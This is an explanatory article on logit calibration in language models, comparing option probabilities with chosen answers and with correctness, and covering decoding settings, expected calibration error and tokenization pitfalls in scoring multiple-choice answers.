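# Logit calibration: checking a language model's answer probabilities against the answers it chooses

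## What logit calibration compares

Logit calibration compares the probability a language model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question with how often the model chooses that option. A researcher records the probabilities, then asks the model the same question many times and counts its choices. If the model assigns option A a probability of 0.64 and chooses it in about 64 out of 100 runs, the probability and the count agree.

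The term "logit calibration" has no settled meaning, however. Most research on the calibration of language models compares a model's probabilities with how often its answers are correct, rather than with the answers it chooses. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because they start from the same probabilities and can use the same formula, but they can give opposite results for the same model.

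### From a question to four probabilities

A prompt, the text given to a model, might ask "What is the capital of Australia?", list the options (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth, and end with "Answer:". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses this layout. Because the model sees the options before it answers, a single token, the letter, can stand for each option, and the model does not have to divide its probability among different wordings of one answer.

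A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. At the position after the colon, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

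The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $e$ is about 2.718. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Suppose the only tokens are the letters A to D, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Option | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Option probability |
|---|---|---|---|
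| (A) Sydney | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 |
| (B) Canberra | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 |
| (C) Melbourne | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 |
| (D) Perth | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 |

The exponentials add up to 11.475, and 7.389 divided by 11.475 is 0.644. An answer whose logit is one higher than another's is 2.718 times as probable, which is why A is between two and three times as probable as B.

A real model also gives some probability to tokens such as "The" or "Sure". Researchers often leave these tokens out, as in the table. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of tokenization in multiple-choice tests, converted only the next-token logits of the option letters into a probability distribution over the answers.

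A decoding rule then picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model would answer A on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so 1,000 runs would give A about 644 times, B 237, C 87 and D 32. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends.

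Most systems also let the user set a temperature, a number $T$ that divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches 0 (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution (at 0.5, option A's probability rises from 0.644 to 0.865), and temperatures above 1 flatten it.

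Some decoding rules also cut off the least probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that always pursuing the most likely text led to repetition, while sampling from the full distribution risked picking tokens from its unreliable tail. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the most probable tokens, including just enough of them for their total probability to reach a chosen threshold. In the example, A, B and C together have a probability of 0.968, so with a threshold of 0.95 the model would never choose D, even though it gives D a probability of 0.032.

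The kind of model matters too. Developers train a base model only to predict the text in a very large collection. To make an instruction-tuned model, they train a base model further to follow requests and reply as an assistant. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes two main stages of this further training. In one, the model learns from instructions paired with good responses. In the other, it learns from pairs of responses, one of which people preferred.

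Text prediction and training on human preferences affect a model's probabilities differently. Text prediction rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs in its training data. Training on human preferences often rewards individual responses, and *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that a model maximises such a reward by putting all its probability on the best response. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier distribution.

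### Agreement with choices and calibration to correctness

The two comparisons differ in what they set beside the option probability, and therefore in the data that a researcher has to collect.

| | Agreement with choices | Calibration to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The option probability should match | the choice frequency, which is the share of repeated runs in which the model chooses the option | the share of answers that are correct |
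| Data | many runs of the same question | many questions; one answer to each is enough |
| Answer key | unnecessary | essential |
| A perfect result at 0.9 | the model chooses the option in 90 of 100 runs | 90 of 100 answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct |

For the question about Australia, the model's probability agrees with its choices if it answers "Sydney" in about 64% of runs, even though Sydney is the wrong answer. One question cannot show whether the model is calibrated to correctness, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and a probability of 0.644 can only match the share of correct answers across many questions.

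Suppose that another model gives Sydney a probability of 0.9 and answers "Sydney" in 900 of 1,000 runs. The probability exactly matches how often the model chooses Sydney, but all 900 answers are wrong. A model that makes this one error can still be calibrated to correctness, because such a model is wrong on one in ten of the questions where it gives an option 0.9. But suppose that the model gives one option 0.9 on each of 100 questions and chooses it in 90% of runs, and that option is correct on only 40 of the questions. The probability matches the choice frequency on every question, but it is 50 percentage points higher than the share of those options that are correct.

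A model can also be almost perfectly calibrated to correctness but have poor logit calibration. For example, it might assign its most probable option 0.644 on each of 100 questions, with that option correct on 64 of them. If the model decodes greedily, it chooses that option on every run, so the choice frequency is 1 and the gap between frequency and probability is 0.356.

Wagner and Abend give a theoretical reason to expect a model's probability of generating an answer to differ from its confidence in that answer. They use the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 60% of the time. A model predicting an unseen toss is right most often if it always answers "heads", so its output probability for heads should be 1, even though the prediction will be correct only 60% of the time. On their account, the output probability reflects what the model ought to output, whereas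 confidence reflects the chance that the answer is correct, and they consider it a mistake to expect the two to match in a model that responds to instructions.

A model's answer probabilities would be certain to agree with its choices if every reply were a single letter sampled from the four options at a temperature of 1, because sampling draws from the same probabilities being tested. With longer replies, the two can disagree. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models did not match the answers in their written text, because a reply may open with a word such as "Sure" or decline to answer.

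Part of the confusion between the comparisons comes from the general definition of calibration. Kadavath and colleagues call a model's predictions calibrated if the probabilities it gives to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. This definition fits whether the outcome is "the model chooses B" or "B is correct". Their study compared the probabilities with how often the answers were correct.

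*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) uses "calibration" for a different comparison, between a model's probabilities and the odds that the prompt states or implies. This comparison uses neither choice frequencies nor an answer key. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7% where the numbers in the prompt implied 50.2%.

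### Calibration curves and expected calibration error

Studies of correctness usually report a curve, a single number or both. Later work on language models adopted the definitions in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which studied networks that classify images and documents. The paper defines "confidence" as the probability of the class that the network predicts. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In a multiple-choice test, the confidence is the probability of the most probable option, which is 0.644 for the question about Australia.

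To draw a calibration curve, or reliability diagram, a researcher groups predictions with similar confidence into bins and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because the answers are correct less often than their probabilities imply.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

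$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins and $n$ predictions. $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Each bin contributes the absolute difference between its accuracy and its mean confidence, weighted by its share of the predictions. The following invented results cover 100 questions in three bins.

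| Confidence | Questions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| above 0.67 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15. This model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. These errors do not cancel across bins because the formula uses the absolute size of each gap. Comparing only the overall mean confidence (0.66) with the overall share correct (0.55) would give a gap of 0.11. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

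Errors can still cancel within a bin, so the result depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. They also draw their curves from the probabilities of all the options but compute the ECE for multiple-choice questions from the most likely option alone. The curve and the ECE in one study can therefore come from different data. Small differences in ECE between studies deserve little weight for these reasons.

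A model can have a low ECE and still answer most questions wrong. For example, a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 and is right on a quarter of the questions has an ECE of zero.

The same formula can measure how well a model's answer probabilities match its choices. The researcher replaces only the share of correct answers, using the choice frequency instead. An ECE of 0.15 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two was used.

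### Other uses of the phrase, and the word "internal"

"Logit calibration" also refers to methods that change logits rather than measuring them. *PALC* (Lee and In, 2026), short for "Preference Alignment via Logit Calibration", presents one for language models. A small additional network compresses the model's hidden states, the intermediate values it computes before its output, and produces a correction to the logits at each position in the text. A single scaling factor sets the strength of the correction while the model is running. The method aims to produce output that people prefer, so it can succeed without the probabilities matching any frequency.

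The phrase has a similar use in research on classifiers, where some classes have far fewer training examples than others. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) groups several methods under the heading "Logits Calibration". One of them subtracts a classifier's logits for a plain white image from its logits for the test image, which removes some of the classifier's built-in bias towards certain classes. He and colleagues, however, use "logit-based" calibration to mean a measurement of correctness.

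Researchers also call the probabilities that come from logits a model's "internal" confidence. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs’ Internal Confidence?* (2024) uses the term in its title, and Lovering and colleagues write that models are often "internally certain" when they should be uncertain. Logits are internal in the sense that chat users do not normally see them, but they are the output of the model's final layer and are used to determine the next token.

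Calling these probabilities beliefs assumes that the model's probability of writing "A" is also its estimate of the probability that A is true. The coin example shows how the two could differ. The assumption is better supported for base models, whose probabilities can track correctness fairly well, than for instruction-tuned ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that instruction tuning systematically breaks the relationship between probability and correctness.

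## Choosing what counts as the model's answer

Researchers have to define a model's choice before they can count its choices. The choice could be a letter sampled from the option probabilities, the most probable letter, the option named in a full written reply, or the option given after a page of reasoning. If it is a sampled letter, the choices can match the probabilities automatically, whatever the model. Under the other definitions, the two can differ, sometimes only because of a software setting.

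### When agreement is automatic

Suppose the answer is a single token, sampled at a temperature of 1 from the same prompt that produced the probabilities, and the software cuts no tokens off. On each run, the software then draws option A with probability $p_A$. Over $R$ runs, the expected choice frequency $f_A$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_A] = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p_A = p_A$$

For the question about Australia, 100 runs might produce "Sydney" 60% or 69% of the time instead of the expected 64%, but these chance differences shrink as the number of runs grows. The result does not depend on what the model has learned, so an untrained network with random weights would pass the same test.

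If the researcher has renormalised the option probabilities, the frequencies must also leave out every run that produced some other token, such as "The".

A comparison of this kind checks only the software. It can reveal that the prompt differed slightly between the two steps, or that a sampling setting was not what the researcher intended. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that a model gives to each whole number when asked for a random one, then checked the computation by drawing 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for the range 1 to 30. The computed probability of a valid reply was 0.150, and 0.144 of the replies were valid. Among valid replies, the number 15 had a computed probability of 0.579 and a frequency of 0.587. Differences this small are consistent with chance. The code passed this check even though the model is a poor source of random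 numbers, since it picked 15 in more than half of its valid replies.

Ansari sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and computed the probabilities at 0.7 as well. The probabilities and the samples must come from the same distribution to agree, but the temperature doesn't have to be 1. Applying the softmax directly to the logits gives the distribution at a temperature of 1.

When a company does not release a model's probabilities, some researchers sample $K$ answers and estimate each option's probability by the share of answers that choose it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, did this with ten samples per question, using a temperature of 1 and no truncation to limit the influence of the sampling method. Such data cannot test whether a model's probabilities agree with its choices, because the estimated probabilities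 are themselves choice frequencies.

### How decoding settings change the choices

The next table compares decoding rules using the same logits for the question about Australia. The last column gives the total variation distance from the original probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It equals the share of choices that would have to move to another option to match the original probabilities.

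| Decoding rule | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.221 |
| Temperature 2.5 | 0.413 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.124 | 0.231 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 |
| Top-p sampling at 0.9 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.032 |

A temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference between the logits of Sydney and Canberra from 1 to 2, so Sydney becomes 7.39 times as probable as Canberra, up from 2.72 times. A temperature of 2.5 reduces the difference to 0.4 and the probability ratio to 1.49. The order of the options stays the same at every temperature, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no option's probability reaches zero.

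A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that when two options are tied for most likely, each one's probability approaches one half as the temperature approaches 0, but a greedy decoder typically always picks whichever comes first in the vocabulary. Small rounding differences can also reverse near-ties. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different hardware and number formats, the top answer under greedy decoding differed in 6.4% of 125 comparisons.

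Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off the least probable tokens and redistributes the probability across those that remain, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains. A small change in the threshold can make an option impossible to choose. With a threshold of 0.9, the software drops Perth and divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.968. A threshold of 0.85 would drop Melbourne as well, because Sydney and Canberra alone add up to 0.881, and would raise Sydney to 0.731.

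The temperature also affects which options the threshold removes. At a temperature of 2.5, the probabilities of the three leading options add up to only 0.876, so a threshold of 0.9 removes nothing. At a temperature of 0.5, the same threshold removes Melbourne and Perth.

Truncation alone may matter little in practice. In Ansari's tests with the range 1 to 30 and a temperature of 1, a truncation threshold of 0.95 moved the models' distributions a median of 0.035 further from an even spread over the numbers. The distributions differed far more between models. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the distance from an even spread was 0.135 in the base model and 0.966 in the instruction-tuned one.

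When an answer is longer than one token, the software applies the temperature at each token, so a researcher cannot simply rescale the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "1" with probability 0.6 and with "4" with probability 0.4. After "1" it writes "3" or "7" with equal probability, and after "4" it always writes "2". At a temperature of 1, the most probable answer is 42, with probability 0.4, while 13 and 17 have 0.3 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of starting with "1" rises to 0.692, so 42 falls to 0.308 and 13 and 17 rise to 0.346 each. Greedy decoding also starts with "1", so it never produces 42, even though 42 is the model's most probable complete answer.

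### Why greedy answers produce a step

Researchers often pool many questions into one calibration curve. For this comparison, the curve plots the share of options chosen against the option probability. If each question has two options whose probabilities add up to one, greedy decoding always chooses the option above 0.5, so the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5.

Every model produces this step, because it follows from the rule "take the larger number". A model that gives its preferred options a probability of 0.51 has the same curve as one that gives them 0.99, except that the points lie at different places along the horizontal axis. The curve's shape therefore contains no information about the model's confidence.

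The ECE doesn't help here either. With a bin boundary at 0.5, it equals one minus the average probability of the preferred option, so it is 0.49 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. The second model's probabilities appear to match its choices better only because they are closer to 0 and 1.

The problem can be hard to see when each question has four options. Greedy decoding still never chooses an option with a probability below 0.25 and always chooses one above 0.5, but between those values the choice depends on the probabilities of the other three. Pooling many questions can therefore produce a gradual slope in the middle of the curve, even though the model makes the same choice every time it answers a given question.

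Sampling at a temperature other than 1 bends the curve in a similar way, and this bend reflects the temperature setting. If one of two options has a probability of 0.7, its expected choice frequency is 0.845 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.584 at 2.5.

### Text answers, reasoning and reworded prompts

The other definitions move further from the token where the researcher read the probabilities. Each one suits a different question.

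| What counts as the answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One sampled letter | Does the software sample from the recorded probabilities? |
| The most probable letter | Which option does the model rank highest? |
| The text answer | Which option does a user receive? |
| The answer after reasoning | Which option does the model reach after working through the question? |
| Answers across reworded prompts | How much does the choice depend on the wording? |

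*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) generated the whole reply with greedy decoding and took the first "A.", "B." or similar as the text answer. The study then recorded the probability of that letter at the point where it appeared. This is the probability of the answer the model wrote, but it depends on all the words before the letter.

Reasoning makes that dependence much stronger. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, point out that after a model has written out its reasoning, the logits give the answer's probability conditional on that reasoning. Suppose half of a model's runs favour A and end with A's probability at 0.98, while the other half favour B and end with A's probability at 0.02. The model chooses A in 50% of runs, but A's final probability is close to 0 or 1 in every run. Averaging that probability over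 many sampled runs would give about 0.5, which matches how often the model chooses A.

Rewording the question raises a similar problem. If a researcher samples one answer letter from each of many versions of a question, the expected frequency of each letter is its average probability across the versions. Comparing that frequency with the letter's probability in one version shows how typical that version is.

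The variation across versions can also come entirely from the wording. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as various described people. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, 50 repeated calls all gave the same answer. Changing the wording and the order of the options between calls moved the combined answers 21% closer to those of real respondents. A choice frequency of 0.6 for A across versions could therefore come from a model that is almost certain of A in three versions out of five and almost certain of B in the other two.

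### Estimating a distribution or giving the best answer

Wagner and Abend argue that a model needs different output probabilities for different tasks. In distribution estimation, its probabilities should match how often each outcome occurs, while in response prediction, it should return the single answer that scores best.

The biased coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, shows the conflict. If a model says "heads" with probability $q$, its expected accuracy on an unseen toss is

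$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is 0.6 when $q$ is 1, but only 0.52 when $q$ is 0.6.

Text prediction uses a different score. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so over many accurate reports of tosses the average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $q$ is 0.6. The best value in the other task is 1, even though both tasks use the same coin and the same possible words.

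Wagner and Abend use this to reinterpret a common finding. Many studies, including Kadavath and colleagues', treat output probabilities as confidence, and many of these report that instruction-tuned models are overconfident. Wagner and Abend expect this result from models that give their best answer, and they call the supposed failure a "category error".

Wagner and Abend also doubt that text prediction alone gives reliable probabilities for events, because people don't mention things in proportion to how often they occur. They cite earlier work that found language models biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow ones. They recommend asking the model to state a probability in its reply. If accuracy is the goal, exaggerating then doesn't help, because the accurate reply is the probability itself.

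This argument is about what the probability means, not whether it matches the model's choices. A model with a $q$ of 1 answers "heads" on every run, as its probability implies.

### The coin test

Jang and colleagues ran a test much like the coin test. They ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 and told it to produce one outcome per call, A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. The model answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Swapping the two probabilities in the prompt changed its answer to B, so it was using the probabilities to choose its answer.

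Raising the temperature could not have corrected this. On some of the distributions they tested, the top two logits differed by more than 14, whereas a 70/30 split requires a difference of 0.85. Reducing the difference that much would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI allowed at most 2.

The result fits Wagner and Abend's description of a model that gives its best single answer but can still state the odds when asked directly. It gives less support to the view that the model's probabilities should be concentrated. The prompt asked for a random draw, so always choosing the likelier outcome did not follow the instruction.

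The ability to describe the distribution is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt had already stated the odds. A harder test used 100 survey questions and did not give the model the distribution of answers. Asking for the distribution helped there too, but the error was still substantial. The model's descriptions were an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when the researchers combined its individual answers.

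Other models do not always choose the likelier side. Xiao and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models 101 coin biases from 0 to 1, sampled each bias 100 times, and added up the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. A model that always chose the likelier side would score about 25, and a perfect sampler would score close to 0. The models scored between 19.8 and 21.0, averaged over four prompt wordings. The wording made a large difference. Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.4 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12.5 when it gave both probabilities.

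Instruction tuning tends to make the problem worse, but not always. Jang and colleagues compared three base models from 2024 with their instruction-tuned versions. On a 70/30 target, the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B had a distance of 0.30 from the target, the value for a model that always gives the likelier answer. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a distance of 0.02, better than its base model's 0.15. But on a fair coin the same tuned model had a distance of 0.41, meaning it gave one side about 91% of the time, so its success at 70/30 may have been partly luck.

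### The case for using token probabilities as confidence

Researchers who use token probabilities as confidence can accept the calculation about the coin and still reject the conclusion, because a model can give the best answer every time without assigning it a probability of 1. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the software decodes greedily, it always answers "heads" and achieves the maximum accuracy, and the 0.6 can still be used as a measure of confidence. Wagner and Abend's own definitions allow for this, since they describe a predictor that learns a distribution and then applies a separate rule to choose from it.

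Text prediction can also reward the right probabilities. When the correct letter follows a multiple-choice question in the training text, the model's penalty is lowest if it gives each letter the probability that it is correct, given the question. Wagner and Abend accept a similar case, in which the writer has seen the coin land and always reports the result truthfully.

The evidence from instruction-tuned models is more mixed. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* found in 2024 that these models' probabilities helped to predict which answers were correct. That would be impossible if the models gave every answer a probability of 1. The probabilities can therefore rank answers by reliability even when they are too high.

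Training can also improve a model's answer probabilities. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) modified a standard method of training on human preferences and tested the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The standard method made calibration much worse than in the base model, while the modified one improved it without reducing accuracy. The paper calls this "logit calibration", although it compares the probabilities with the correct answers rather than the answers the model chooses. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models directly to match chosen target distributions, which addresses their failure to produce random draws.

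These replies show that accuracy and calibration to correctness are compatible. For the coin, however, no model can have both of them and also agree with its choices:

| Probability of heads | Decoding | Accuracy | Calibrated to correctness | Agrees with choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | Greedy | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 1 | Either | 0.60 | No | Yes |

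The second row has clear advantages for factual questions, because the user gets the best answer and the probability shows how far to trust it. Lovering and colleagues describe a case where the first row is better. If a city has hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model recommends the same one to everyone, each recommendation is reasonable on its own, but the other restaurants lose customers.

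## Reading the probabilities of the options

Once researchers decide what counts as the model's answer, they need the probability of each option where that answer begins. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so the calculation takes a few lines of code. Most mistakes happen before this calculation, when the code selects logits from the wrong position or for the wrong tokens. These mistakes are easy to miss because the code still returns four plausible probabilities that add up to one.

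### The procedure in order

1. Apply the chat template. This is the fixed layout, with special marker tokens, that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply. Each instruction-tuned model has its own, and a base model needs none.
2. Fix the scored position, the point in the text whose next token will count as the answer. It normally comes straight after the marker that opens the assistant's reply. If the researcher starts the reply with an answer stem, such as "The correct option is:", it comes after the stem. Save the exact text up to this point.
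3. Encode each option as a continuation of that text. Run the tokenizer on the whole prompt with the option attached, and take the tokens that the option adds.
4. Check that the options' first tokens differ from one another.
5. Record the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and the option mass. Read a few complete replies as well.
6. Only then renormalise.

Steps 3 to 5 follow checks that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, recommend. They define option mass as

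$$\mu = \sum_{t \in F} p(t)$$

where $F$ is the set of the options' first tokens and $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ at the scored position. Each token counts once, even if several options share it. In one of their tests, adding up the options one by one gave a "probability" of 4.985, because all five options began with the same token, whose probability was 0.997.

For options longer than one token, $\mu$ is an upper limit because an option's first token can also begin other answers. For example, the first token of "90" might be "9", which could also begin "95". Appending an option to the prompt can change how the tokenizer divides the end of the prompt. The option then has no separate first token, and the researcher should record a missing value instead of a zero.

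The template's settings matter too. Some models have a setting that makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. With this setting on, the marker that opens the reasoning was the most probable first token for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on all 64 questions that Guo, Zhang and colleagues tried.

*Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that any reading of a model's confidence depends on the protocol used to obtain it. Its reporting checklist includes which answer the researcher scored, how they read the token probabilities, and what context came before.

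### What renormalisation hides

Renormalisation divides each option's probability by the option mass. In the question about Australia, the four letters were the only tokens, so the option mass was 1. The next table adds the word "The" with a logit of 10 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

| Token | Logit | Probability | After renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 10 | 0.99948 | left out |
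| A | 2 | 0.00034 | 0.644 |
| B | 1 | 0.00012 | 0.237 |
| C | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.087 |
| D | −1 | 0.00002 | 0.032 |

The last column is the same as before. But at temperature 1, this model would begin about 9,995 of 10,000 replies with "The", so the renormalised 0.644 applies only to the other five.

The option mass limits how far the option probabilities can be from the model's choices. Suppose that a reply beginning with a letter always counts as a choice of that letter, and that the software samples at a temperature of 1. If $p_A$ is the probability of A before renormalisation, the expected choice frequency $f_A$ must satisfy

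$$p_A \le f_A \le p_A + (1 - \mu)$$

The lower limit applies if no other reply chooses A, and the upper limit applies if all of them do. With an option mass of 0.95 and a $p_A$ of 0.61, the choice frequency lies between 0.61 and 0.66. With the table's values, it could be anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.9998. The higher the option mass, the more narrowly the probabilities limit the choice frequency before anyone samples a reply.

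### The space before the answer letter

Many prompts end with "Answer:", followed by a space and then the answer letter. Most tokenizers have two tokens for each letter, one that includes a leading space and one that doesn't. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. A researcher can end the prompt with a space and read the probability of "D", or end it at the colon and read the probability of " D". The finished text looks the same either way, but the model receives different tokens.

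*Mind the Gap* compared the two methods on 15 models because published studies and evaluation software were divided between them. It used MMLU, a common test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, and five other question sets. On MMLU, every model was more accurate when the space and the letter formed a single token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of the 15. Most gains were small; Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. The largest gain was 11.7 percentage points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on one of the other question sets.

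The choice of token also changed which model came first on MMLU. With a separate space, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9%. With a joined space, Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%.

The study also measured calibration to correctness. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE fell from 2.58 to 0.50 on a percentage scale (0.0258 to 0.0050 in the units of the formula given earlier). On MMLU, the ECE fell for 12 of the 15 models but rose for the other three, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, from 3.91 to 4.87. These figures don't measure agreement with the models' choices, since the study did not sample repeated answers.

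There is a reasonable case for each method. A letter without a space is the same token that appears in the prompt's list of options. A letter with a space is the token that the tokenizer normally produces after "Answer:", so it is more likely to have appeared there in the training data. The results favour the second argument. They also show that the choice of token can affect accuracy more than the order of the options does. Across five random reorderings of the options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B varied by about 1 point when the space was a separate token, while joining the space to the letter raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points in each ordering.

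The two methods gave identical results for Llama 3.1 8B when the labels were numbers. Its tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and "1", so the final token is the same with both methods.

*Mind the Gap* recommends tokenizing the space together with the answer letter, but this doesn't suit every prompt. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found that the chat templates for Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B end without a space or a new line, so these models often write one before they answer. In a test where the permitted answers were numbers, Falcon's most probable token was a space on 35 of the 64 items and a new line on the other 29. Adding the missing space to the prompt made a permitted number the most probable token on 63 of the 64 items.

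Attaching the space to the options instead can make them all start with the same token. G-Eval, a method that uses a language model to rate texts, has a prompt that ends at a colon. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues put a space before each of its five ratings, the option mass on Qwen3-4B rose from 0.00001 to 0.994. But the 0.994 was the probability of the space token that now began every rating, so all five had identical first-token scores.

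Tokenizing the options separately from the prompt can make the measured option mass too high or too low. On Mistral 7B, it gave 0.45, which was the probability of a space marker, while tokenizing in context gave 0.000004. On Phi-3 Mini, with an answer stem, it gave 0.00000001 when the correct figure was 0.93.

### When the model answers a different question

The main experiment in *Scoring the Wrong Question* shows how reading the options' probabilities can fail even when the tokens are right. A model first compresses a passage from a reading exam into a note of at most 32 words. The same model then answers a multiple-choice question about the passage using only the note. In a separate prompt, it is given the note and the question and forecasts how many of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly. The permitted forecasts are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

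This last prompt quotes the full exam question, including its closing instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. The request for a forecast comes after that instruction.

On three Qwen3 models, the most probable first token was an answer letter on 95% to 98% of 64 items. In one example, the letter A had a probability of almost 1, and the five permitted forecasts together had $5 \times 10^{-12}$. When the model wrote its full reply, it gave "A" and then "50" on a new line, so the forecast came one line after the position that the scoring code read.

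Renormalisation conceals a small option mass. The study turned the five probabilities into a single forecast by averaging 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, weighted by the renormalised probabilities. The result is always a reasonable-looking number between 0.1 and 0.9, however small the option mass.

To test whether these forecasts carried any information, the study used the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen passage where the reader was right has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one where it was wrong, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Over 240 passages, the three Qwen3 models had an average AUC of 0.4929.

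Deleting the line that asked for a letter confirmed the cause, because an answer letter was then never the most probable token on the Qwen3 models. The failure also depends on the wording of the rest of the prompt. A language model wrote two alternative prompts from a description of the task that did not mention the failure, and neither prompt produced the failure on any of the eight models tested.

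### Answer stems

An answer stem moves the scored position to a place where the answer should come next. Guo, Zhang and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about " and read the token after it. The median option mass rose from below one half to above it on all nine models they scored with this prompt. The average AUC for the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.4929 to 0.6152. The 95% interval for this gain is 0.04 to 0.20, but the interval for Qwen3-14B alone includes zero.

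The forecasts were still poor as probabilities. The study also reports the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The stem reduced the score from 0.475 to 0.254, but always forecasting 0.5 would give 0.250.

Other fixes helped less than the stem. Putting the quoted question between BEGIN and END markers, with a request not to answer it, left the option mass below one half on 43 of 64 items on Qwen3-4B, compared with only two items with the stem.

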